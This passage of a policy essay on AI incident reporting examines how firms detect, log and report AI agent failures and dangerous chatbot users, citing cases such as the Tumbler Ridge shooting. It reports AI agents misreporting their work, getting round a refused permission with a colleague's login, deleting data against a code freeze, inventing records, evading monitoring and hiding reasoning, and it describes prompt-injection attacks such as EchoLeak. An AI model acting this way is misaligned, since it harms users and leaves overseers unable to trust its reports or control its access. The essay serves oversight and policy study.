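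The manufacturer should check early for a software fault, which could explain both the login and the false report. If the browser's password manager filled in the colleague's saved details when the page reloaded, the agent might have had no information showing that it was using her account. Its report would then have been an error rather than deception. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Here the most important detail is which account was signed in when the agent submitted the order.

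A vague instruction such as "Get these parts ordered today" might have led the agent to look for a way around the refusal, but it wouldn't explain why the agent left the refusal out of its report.

To rule out an attack, the manufacturer needs to know what the agent read as well as what it did. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and followed them anyway.

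If the manufacturer rules out all three of these explanations, an alignment failure becomes the most likely one. Direct evidence would have to come mostly from reruns and from the model's reasoning. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, describes a coding agent that noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests successfully. A user who saw only the final message would have had no reason to doubt it.

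Even with a model's full reasoning, a deployer may still be unable to recognise an alignment failure. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They also cite research showing that a developer who penalises suspicious reasoning during training can teach a model to hide its bad behaviour.

### How people notice failures

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The study covered hundreds of thousands of incident records from June 2020 to February 2024.

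This supports the idea that monitors miss a lot, but it is weak evidence about alignment failures. The "people" included Microsoft's engineers as well as customers. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The study also covers only detected incidents, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

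Most of the incidents also did not concern a model's behaviour. Among the severe cases that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 49.8% involved poor performance, such as slow or failing services, and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, which users often reported. The five categories of cause, which together account for every case, were infrastructure, configuration, code bugs, customers' incorrect use and operators' errors. None of them covers a working model that did something nobody wanted.

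Studies of coding agents are more relevant. Zhang's Transluce study examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about another 2%. If the manufacturer's agent seriously misrepresented its success at the same rate, staff who thoroughly checked 50 random tasks would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one case, rising to about 95% with 150 tasks.

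Less serious misreporting is probably much more common. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review sets of files, then compared each agent's final report with the record of which files it had opened. In two-thirds of the runs the agent skipped some files, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. Agents that overclaimed missed almost twice as many planted defects as agents that opened everything. These were test tasks, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. But a deployer could compare reports with records in the same way without knowing anything about the model's training or motives.

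*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined real conversations in which an agent admitted that it had misreported its work. The agents most often overstated their success. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages and almost 13 minutes to deal with a false report. The sample would not include cases in which the agent never admitted misreporting.

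The best-known case at a customer firm happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. According to *AI Agent掩盖错误风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, but it deleted live data that included records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It also invented 4,000 records of people and falsely reported that it had solved bugs.

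The agent then said that nobody could recover the deleted data, but a rollback to an earlier version of the database was possible. Replit confirmed the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The false statements had delayed the recovery, but exposing them did not require the model's reasoning or training records. In a similar case from February 2026, an agent called CoFounderGPT repeatedly told its user that it had repaired a dashboard when the fault was still there, and invented data to make the repair look real.

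Deployers can build such comparisons into their routine. In *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, Zafar (2026), an engineer who builds tools for agents, recommends checks that never rely on the agent's word and that treat "I couldn't check" as a separate result. For the manufacturer, a check could compare each order with the account that placed it. If the account log was missing, the check should return "I couldn't check" rather than a pass.

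### Whether only developers can diagnose

Arguably, deployers should leave alignment failures to developers, who have the records and expertise to diagnose them. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have complete documentation of their systems and access to them. Developers may also be the first to notice a failure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing its test records, and none of the organisations had detected them before Anthropic made contact, according to Fortune (2026).

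But developers can't always explain a failure either. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model too flattering. OpenAI had all the training records, but could say only that several changes might have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial.

Developers also have a commercial interest in how a failure is diagnosed. Anthropic described its intrusions as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure. That may be right, but it is the less damaging explanation for a company that sells the models, and outsiders would need the test records to check it. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to share some of what they learn.

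A deployer can report a failure without diagnosing it. The manufacturer needs to describe what the agent did, not determine whether training caused it. The description lets the developer or an independent investigator know there is something to examine. The manufacturer still has to notice the behaviour, and its staff may leave out a detail that later turns out to matter, such as the password manager. A good form would therefore ask for specific facts.

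### What a first report should ask

Sidhu and colleagues compare three reporting templates and propose their own.

| Template | What it asks about the system | What it asks about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Product identifiers and software versions | What went wrong and the likely cause; the definitive cause can wait for the final report |
| OECD | How the system was in use, how independently it acted, and whether several systems interacted | Whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error |
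| CSET | Technical documents, such as descriptions of the model and its data | Detailed categories from the start |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Model and version, actual use, autonomy and connected tools | Suspected factors, separate from a description of observable behaviour |

The OECD and CSET templates would give more material for comparing incidents, but a small deployer would struggle to complete them in the first few days. Sidhu and colleagues tell reporters to avoid causal explanations when describing what the system did. Suspected causes go in a separate part of the form, where "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Reporters also mark dates and the scale of the harm as known, estimated or unknown. Follow-up and final reports carry the same incident number as the first, so the reporter can add information as it emerges.

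A useful first report from the manufacturer might read as follows.

*At 10:41 the purchasing system refused the agent's account. At 10:43 it accepted an order from an employee's account while the agent was working on the same order. The employee says she did not place it. At 10:44 the agent reported that the order had gone through normally. We do not know how it obtained her login.*

To write "The agent stole a password to get around our controls" is to assume that the agent understood the refusal and went looking for the password. If the password manager turned out to be responsible, the report would be wrong, and anyone who had counted it as an alignment failure would have to correct their count.

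Chen and colleagues give further reasons to leave the cause for later. They found that the same symptom could have several causes. For example, faulty graphics chips can make a model produce gibberish, which could look like a problem with the model itself. Engineers also often contained a problem without repairing its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of severe incidents by changing code. Of the incidents that people reported, 14.3% had to be moved between teams, and a wrong guess about the cause could send even more reports to the wrong place.

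Leaving out the cause would lose information, since the employee may know where she stored her password. A separate box lets her say so without mixing her theory with the facts. The box is also consistent with the sample rule for agents in the previous section, which does not require deployers to establish a cause.

The form Sidhu and colleagues propose still needs a change to cover near misses. Its field for the type of harm lists options from physical to reputational harm, plus "other", but has no option for an event that did no harm. The manufacturer would have to write "none" under "other".

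### How long the evidence lasts

A report that leaves the cause to a later investigation is useful only if the evidence still exists by then. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they kept none of this data unless the law required it. Under such an agreement, the manufacturer's own logs might be the only record of what its agent did.

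A 30-day retention period for records can easily be too short. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July 2026. If the only record had been kept for 30 days, it would have expired in mid-August, more than a month before Anthropic discovered the tip.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce logs, which must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory a little at a time. The Act also does not specify that the logs must cover an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory, or tasks it passes to other agents. The EU has postponed these rules, and they would not normally cover a purchasing agent.

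Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard initial period and extending that period if an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account, which would include the manufacturer's agent. As soon as the manufacturer notices the odd order, it should save its own records and ask the developer to do the same, even if it hasn't yet decided whether to report. Members of the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would have to preserve much of this evidence anyway.

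### Knowing which agent acted

Logs also have to show who took each action. Pustozerova and colleagues want logs to record the identity behind every use of a tool, including whether the agent was acting with a particular person's permissions or under its own account.

A separate account for the agent would not have solved the manufacturer's problem, because the agent switched to a colleague's account. The manufacturer would need to give each of the agent's tasks an identifier and attach it to every action, whichever account the agent used. It could then match the order to the agent's task. It should also record the exact version of the model, so that the developer can rerun the task on the same version.

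Investigators must also be able to understand the log. An agent that operates a web browser may leave a record of clicks at particular points on the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that investigators need to know what a click did, such as pressing "approve".

People outside the company have even less information. The false police tip included the sentence "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A detective would naturally assume a person wrote it. If websites could recognise agents, and agents had to identify the company operating them, the police might have been able to ask Anthropic about the tip straight away.

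### What the logs reveal about people

The records used to explain an agent's behaviour can also expose employees and customers. A complete log of the purchasing agent's work might contain staff emails, suppliers' prices and the colleague's password. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can sometimes still work out whom the data describes, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. An attacker could cause an incident at a company hoping that its report would reveal confidential information. Ezell and colleagues would put an edited version of the log in the report and let investigators request the rest. The manufacturer could remove the password and the prices and still show that the system refused the agent before the order went through.

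Privacy also affects the design of the form. Pustozerova and colleagues prefer broad categories to free text in standardised reports because written accounts and rare combinations of details can identify people. But a few sentences would have described the two minutes between the refusal and the order more clearly than any list of categories. The receiving body could keep the written account confidential and publish only the categories, but other deployers would then learn less about what to look for.

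## What the receiving body must do with reports

A report is useless if nobody acts on it, and a company can't learn which reports are worth sending unless somebody tells it. American banks still rarely find out whether any of their suspicious activity reports (SARs) helped.

### What banks seldom hear

In 2019 GAO found that FinCEN and some law enforcement agencies had figures on how useful bank reports were but did not share them consistently. FinCEN sometimes mentioned the figures in speeches. In 2017 it had also begun telling individual institutions how useful their own reports were, but it did so irregularly and reached few institutions.

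Congress tried to change this with a law enacted in January 2021. It required the Justice Department to produce annual statistics on how often reports led to steps such as a subpoena, how soon investigators used reports after they were filed, and how many arrests and convictions were related to them. The Treasury would use the figures to improve its feedback to banks and to reconsider what banks had to report. FinCEN also had to tell each institution, as far as practicable, which of its SARs had proved useful.

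The Justice Department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the new statistics. The department had approached 18 agencies, according to GAO, and 12 described in words how they used the reports. The department's report did not include two agencies that did keep some figures, the Secret Service and the criminal investigators of the IRS. The department said it had emailed both and received no answer. The IRS employee responsible for such requests had left.

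Officials also gave more substantial reasons. An investigator may read over 100 bank reports in one case, each leading to others, so it is hard to say which produced a conviction. Nobody had defined what it means to "use" a report. Prosecutors commonly avoid citing the reports in court because they are confidential, so court files don't show which ones mattered. Officials also said that tracing this with their current systems would cost too much.

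But a bank can improve its reports without knowing about convictions. Suppose it files 600 SARs a year about structuring and 400 about fraud, and investigators open 6 of the structuring reports and 120 of the fraud reports. Knowing those counts would give the compliance officer grounds to be more selective about reporting structuring. The secrecy rules wouldn't prevent banks from receiving the counts because, as GAO points out, the rules cover individual reports and not summaries. A summary for a bank that files very few SARs might reveal too much, but FinCEN could group small banks together.

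Without such figures, a bank hears mainly about the reports it failed to file. Butler's *More SARs, not better ones* quotes Jim Richards, a former anti-money-laundering chief at Wells Fargo, as saying that nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too much. Every correction therefore pushes the bank to file more.

British experience suggests that a lack of feedback also makes the reports worse. Officials at the UK's financial intelligence unit told GAO that the quality of reports fell after they moved staff from outreach to processing to handle the volume of SARs. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reached a similar conclusion about the UK in 2018. GAO gives no measurements of the decline, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that an excess of reports can perpetuate itself.

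Feedback in the United States has improved somewhat. The Justice Department's second report contained more statistics, and in March 2025 the IRS (2025) announced a programme called CI-FIRST, under which it promises to give banks figures on how its investigators use their SARs and advice on what to include in them. In February 2026 the IRS described the programme as delivering feedback, but did not say how many banks had received any.

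### Why one firm's experience is not enough

Deployers need information from the receiving body even more than banks do, because one firm may see a rare failure too few times to notice a pattern. Suppose an agent gets around a refused permission once in 50,000 tasks. A firm that gives it 5,000 tasks a month would see the failure about once every ten months, and about 30% of such firms wouldn't see it at all in a given year.

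Together, 400 such firms would give the agent two million tasks a month, and the failure would occur about 40 times. Even if the firms noticed and reported only one case in 20, the receiving body would get two reports a month. It could then see what the cases had in common, such as the model version.

Pooling reports would also make a change in the failure rate easier to detect. If an update doubled the rate, each firm would go from one case every ten months to one every five, which it could easily mistake for chance. Across all 400 firms, the number would rise from 40 a month to 80. If the receiving body received reports of only one case in 20, the rise would be from two a month to four, and it might need several months to be sure. It would also need to know how many tasks the agents had performed, because doubling their use would also double the failures.

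Companies can pool some information themselves. More than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing with one another, according to FinCEN. But only about 1.4% of the SARs filed in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing.

### From one report to a revised rule

If the manufacturer reports the purchasing agent's order to a national AI agency, the agency should first acknowledge the report, which it could do automatically with a date and a reference number. Railway workers who report close calls get proof of filing, as pilots do, according to NASA's *Report Processing*. The manufacturer would need similar proof to show that it had met a deadline or qualified for a safe harbour.

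The receiving body then has to sort the reports by urgency. At NASA's aviation reporting system, two experts read every report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021). Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* says the first sorting typically took little more than a day in 2012. At an AI agency, engineers would do this work. They might prioritize cases where the AI agent is still running or many other firms use the same model.

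Next, the agency's analysts would merge duplicates. The manufacturer, the developer and the supplier might all report the same order, each with facts the others lack. In aviation, about 20% of reports concerned events that more than one person had reported, according to NASA (2013). A borrowed login at another firm is a separate event, even if the same fault in the model caused it. The analysts should link the two events but count both, because otherwise 40 failures with the same cause could be counted as one.

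The agency would then ask for missing records, which might include the account log from the manufacturer and the model's reasoning from the developer. If the developer deletes records after 30 days, the agency would have to ask quickly. Follow-up takes time. According to an older InvestigateWest article, about ten part-time experts at NASA's aviation system reviewed every report but fully processed only 20%, which included contacting the reporter. FinCEN can also question banks that filed nothing. In fiscal 2025 it forwarded 1,065 requests from investigators about 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses.

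Using the records, the agency and the developer could try to reproduce the failure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, lets outside experts and companies take part. Wei and Heim write that this makes companies more willing to cooperate, because they gain access to information about the accident. An AI developer could similarly work with an AI safety institute, a government body that tests models.

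Good reports greatly reduce the number of runs this step requires. The developer would need about 150,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 50,000 tasks. But suppose the reports show that the failure occurs only after a refused permission, and one task in 500 involves a refusal. The failure rate among those tasks is one in 100, so about 300 runs that include a refusal would be enough.

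The agency shouldn't wait for a full explanation before warning other deployers. It could tell them straight away to remove stored logins from any computer an agent uses. The developer could send the warning to its customers, and the agency could publish it for users of open-weight models, whom the developer may not know. NASA's monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, says the aviation reporting system has issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 250 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on them, but its *Program Outputs* explains that it sends them to people with the authority to investigate and correct the problem. FinCEN also warns banks about new kinds of crime. In November 2024, it issued an alert about fraudsters using deepfakes against financial institutions.

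Once the developer says it has fixed the problem, someone else should check. The institute could repeat the 300 runs on the new version. If it sees no failures, the rate has probably fallen, but it would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is now below one in 1,000. It should also vary the task, in case the developer has trained the model only to pass the original test.

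GAO does something similar when it publishes whether agencies have carried out its recommendations, but its record shows that a check can be too easy to pass. In 2019 it recommended that FinCEN review ways to give institutions regular feedback. GAO later marked this as implemented, partly because FinCEN planned to open a liaison office. When GAO examined the plan in 2022, the office had received no additional funding and FinCEN had hired no new staff for it. FinCEN had done what GAO literally recommended, which was to review its options. For AI, the institute should test the model's behaviour rather than accept a plan to change it.

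The agency would then tell the manufacturer what had happened. FinCEN writes to institutions whose reports contributed to cases that investigators nominate for its annual awards. In fiscal 2025, 1,414 of about 335,000 registered filers had filed reports that supported such cases. These letters may encourage good reporting, but they go only to filers whose reports helped. An AI agency should also tell deployers when a report added nothing, perhaps because the developer had already fixed the fault.

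Finally, the agency would use what it had learned to revise the threshold, as American car regulators did in 2025. It could stop requiring individual notices about a failure it understood, or add a new behaviour to the list. It could also shorten the form. GAO (2024) concluded that removing rarely used fields from the form for cash reports could save banks work without making the reports less useful to investigators. California's lawmakers could review their threshold each year when the emergency office publishes its summary of critical safety incidents.

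### When software writes and sorts the reports

AI can rank reports much faster than people can read them, and a good ranking makes a flood of reports less harmful. But software that learned from past reports may rank a new kind of failure low because no similar report has mattered before. The agency should therefore have people read a random sample of the low-ranked reports. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports, reads the top 500, and samples 200 of the remaining 9,500. If one of the 200 describes a serious failure, there may be about 50 more among the reports nobody read. An estimate based on one case is very rough, but that case would be reason enough to read more of the low-ranked reports.

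The reports could also interfere with the ranking. If an attacker planted an instruction that misled the manufacturer's agent, the log attached to the report may contain that instruction, and the agency's model might follow it too. The agency should allow the model only to rank reports, and should keep a record of the order in which they arrived so that staff can check the ranking.

AI also makes reports less work to write. Butler expects banks' use of AI agents to cause a surge in SARs over the next two to four years, because a small team that now handles a few cases a week could handle dozens. Richards predicts more reports, but not necessarily better ones. These are forecasts, but they fit Takáts's model, in which lower filing costs make banks less selective.

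False reports would also become easier to produce. A competitor could have a model write 1,000 accounts of a rival's agent stealing logins, each with a different company and different details. An agency that only counted reports would think it had found a widespread failure. An AI system might also file a false report without being asked, as Anthropic's model did when it sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a murder.

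*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how one person can undermine a network by creating many fake identities, and proposes ways to link an agent to a real person or company without making the identity public. An AI agency could apply the same idea to the people who file reports, by having deployers file through a verified account. The agency would still read reports from anyone else, but would not include them in its failure rates until it had checked them. The developer's records could often show whether the agent had carried out the task, although this wouldn't work for open-weight models.

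Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons individuals don't report, so identity checks would deter some of them. The agency could keep an employee's name confidential and still call her back, which it couldn't do if she reported anonymously.

Chan and colleagues would also let AI agents report incidents involving other agents. A supplier's sales agent might notice that the manufacturer's order came from a different account than usual. Their reports could reveal failures that no person sees, but agents could produce enormous numbers of them, so the agency would probably want them as periodic counts.

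### Who should receive reports

People usually report a problem to whoever is closest. Wei and Heim cite a European poll of consumers who had problems with products. Of those who reported them, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a public authority. Reports of many AI failures will therefore reach the deployer or the developer first, whatever the law requires.

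The developer needs the technical details to repair the model. But if it is the only recipient, it also decides whether the failure is serious, whether to warn other customers, and when the problem is solved. Each decision can cost it sales or expose it to a lawsuit. A developer also sees only its own models' failures, so it can't tell whether a competitor's models have the same weakness. The law could let deployers report through the developer but require the developer to forward the reports unedited.

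A regulator can demand records and order a developer to act, but deployers may hesitate to report failures to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to invite reports that make its own supervision look bad. An AI safety institute has the skills to reproduce failures and usually cannot punish anyone, but without a legal right to records it depends on developers' cooperation. An independent investigator of the kind GovAI recommends would be better protected from industry and politics, although a government would have to create and fund it.

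Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Separate channels for the two aims could still receive reports through a single office. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of report and passes each to the right agency, such as a railway accident to the railway regulator. An AI deployer could similarly send all its reports to one address, where staff would forward reports of serious harm to the regulator and near misses to a confidential channel at the institute. The deployer would have to know before filing which kinds of report were confidential, or it might not file at all.

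The best recipient for near-miss reports is probably a technical body that cannot fine the deployer but can require the developer to answer its questions. Little of this arrangement exists. California's frontier developers submit confidential reports through a page described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which places AI incidents alongside the state's cybersecurity work.

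McGregor thinks governments should start with AI security incidents, because they already have institutions for sharing information about software flaws and because powerful companies have less reason to object. They could extend the system to other failures later. He thinks one possible starting point is H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting. A system that starts with security might accept the purchasing agent's case as unauthorised use of a login, but would probably leave out an agent that only lied about finished work.

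### How to tell whether the system works

The number of reports is a poor measure of whether the system works. It can rise because agents fail more often, more firms use them, firms fear penalties, or software writes the forms. Reports can also be hard to count. According to Butler, the published SAR totals omit follow-up and corrected reports, and including these would raise the totals by about 20%.

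The share of reports that lead to a fix is more informative. If 40 reports help identify one fault, all 40 should count, or the measure would discourage pooling reports. The agency should also publish the number of faults fixed and how serious they were. Otherwise, the agency could raise the percentage by rejecting difficult reports, and a developer could raise it by making many trivial repairs.

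An agency also needs to know what it missed. Suppose lawsuits, journalists and audits of agents' logs reveal 30 serious failures in a year. The agency could search its files for earlier reports of each one.

| What the agency's files show | Failures | What probably needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had reported the failure | 18 | The threshold, protection for reporters, or deployers' monitoring |
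| Somebody had reported it, but nobody followed it up | 9 | Sorting or staffing |
| The agency had followed it up, but the fix did not work | 3 | Checking of fixes |

Deployers or developers had reported 40% of these failures, but most of those reports had been overlooked among the many others the agency received. This agency has problems with both underreporting and an excess of reports, which a count of its reports would not reveal. Some industries report a much larger share of incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike is easier to recognise than an alignment failure, so an AI agency shouldn't expect to match that figure soon.

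Surveys of users are a weaker measure. GAO found that only 2% to 10% of those FinCEN surveyed between 2018 and 2022 responded, and that FinCEN had not checked whether the people who answered differed from those who didn't. In its review of fiscal 2025, FinCEN acknowledged that nobody had yet done this analysis.

The share of investigations that begin with a report is a better measure, but it can still be hard to interpret. In fiscal 2020 and 2021, 13% of IRS criminal investigations began with bank reports, compared with 11.7% in fiscal 2025. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the Bank Secrecy Act, concludes that the reports have become less valuable for the fourth year in a row. That may be true, but the share would also fall if the IRS found more cases in other ways.

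The most important measure is whether fewer people come to harm. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Researchers could compare AI failures in the same way if some states required deployers to report and others did not, but they would need a count of failures that didn't depend on the reports.

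## Reports about users who misuse AI

A company that finds a person using its AI system to plan a crime must decide whether to report a customer, whereas the manufacturer that reports its purchasing agent is reporting on its own system. Of all AI reports, those about customers most resemble a bank's suspicious activity reports (SARs). In both, software monitors customers and raises alerts, employees review the alerts, and the company tells the authorities about some of the people involved.

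The law sets out when a bank must report a customer, but AI companies have mostly made their own rules for when to call the police. A warning about an attack is also more urgent than most SARs, because it is useless unless somebody acts on it before the attack. And chatbot companies see more intimate material than banks do. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and violent fantasies, and ask for help with crime novels, so a reviewer may struggle to tell a real plan from fantasy or fiction.

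### Missed threats and innocent people

The company can fail to report somebody dangerous, or it can report somebody harmless. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 100 of them are planning an attack and mention it. Software flags 90 of those 100, along with one in 1,000 of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Employees then decide whom to report.

| Reviewers' standard | Attackers reported | Innocent people reported | Attackers as a share of reports |
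|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refer 80% of flagged attackers and 1% of the others | 72 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Loose: refer 90% of flagged attackers and 5% of the others | 81 | 5,000 | 1 in 63 |

Under the looser standard, companies report nine more attackers and 4,000 more innocent people to the police. Preventing nine attacks would matter a great deal, but the police would have to find the attackers among almost five times as many people.

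When a company fails to report a real threat, the victims suffer most, though the company may face lawsuits and a scandal. When it reports an innocent person, that person may get a visit from the police and a police record, and the police waste their time. The company loses very little unless its users hear about it and leave. It therefore has good reason to report too many people after a well-publicised attack, whereas before one, not reporting saves money and upsets no customers.

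### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that her conversations described scenarios involving gun violence and that some employees urged the company to alert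 Canadian police.

OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). OpenAI decided the account did not meet this threshold. It banned her but told no one outside the company. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

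After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Banning a user without a referral to the police can be the worst option, because it alerts the user that somebody has noticed without informing the police.

British Columbia later claimed that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It could have, but nobody can know what the police would have done in June 2025 with an account that described no definite plan. The shooting shows that a threshold requiring signs of imminent violence can miss somebody who attacks eight months later.

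### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out the company's response in a letter to the minister for AI, Evan Solomon.

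OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user who poses a risk of imminent violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if the company discovered it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

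According to the letter, the work with experts took place "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, the account may already have qualified for a referral while there was still time to act, but nobody had reviewed it again. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI for this kind of second look at every message it had flagged in the past year. He said the company had agreed, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that its spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. The request was sensible because a company that lowers its threshold has admitted that some of its earlier decisions were wrong, and the people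 involved may still be dangerous.

### What Canadian authorities asked for

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user to the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reports.

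British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California the same month. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the chat history with the province.

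Researchers at McGill University had urged ministers to bring chatbots under a revised online harms law, in a memo by Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. It does cover chatbots, but the text published by the Parliament of Canada contains no duty to notify the police. Its main provisions on threats are these:

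- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being on the other end.
- The company must give a new Digital Safety Commission its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about users who may kill or seriously injure others.
- It must also tell the Commission how many notifications it made, to which forces and in what circumstances. The version it publishes must leave out the circumstances.
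- The government may add further measures for such emergencies by regulation.

A company with no criteria could apparently comply with the online safety bill by stating that it has none. B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma welcomed the bill, though it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

The bill borrows a rule from banking by forbidding a social media platform that tells users what it did about a post to tell them that it reported the post to the police. The chatbot provisions contain no such ban, so the bill would let a chatbot company warn a user it had just reported.

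### Whether the law should require referrals

Giansante argues that AI companies should not be able to set their own thresholds for reporting users, since banks must report suspected laundering and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. She expects AI companies to favour inaction as long as they face no consequences for getting it wrong.

The comparison with banks supports her argument less than she suggests, because banks' duty to report has produced a very large number of reports, many of little use. A doctor who reports a patient has usually met the patient, whereas an AI company's reviewer has only text. But her point about accountability still holds. A law could set the threshold for reporting, or require companies to defend their own to a regulator, without copying the banks' low standard of suspicion.

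Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, fears instead that companies will report too much. In an opinion article for The Epoch Times, he argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push them to report innocent users "out of an abundance of caution". Police could then read private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

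Neilson overstates the duty to interrupt a conversation. He reads it as a duty to refer the conversation to a crisis service, possibly the police, but the bill only requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service. His stronger argument is that once companies have to disclose how many users they reported, a low number will look bad after the next attack, while nobody will count how many of the reported users were innocent. The Commission could reduce the pressure to over-report by also asking how many referrals the police found useful.

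Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. As of 5 December, the bill was still in committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that the minister says he is open to changes, and that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association has warned that platforms may suppress lawful expression to avoid fines.

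### The CyberTipline

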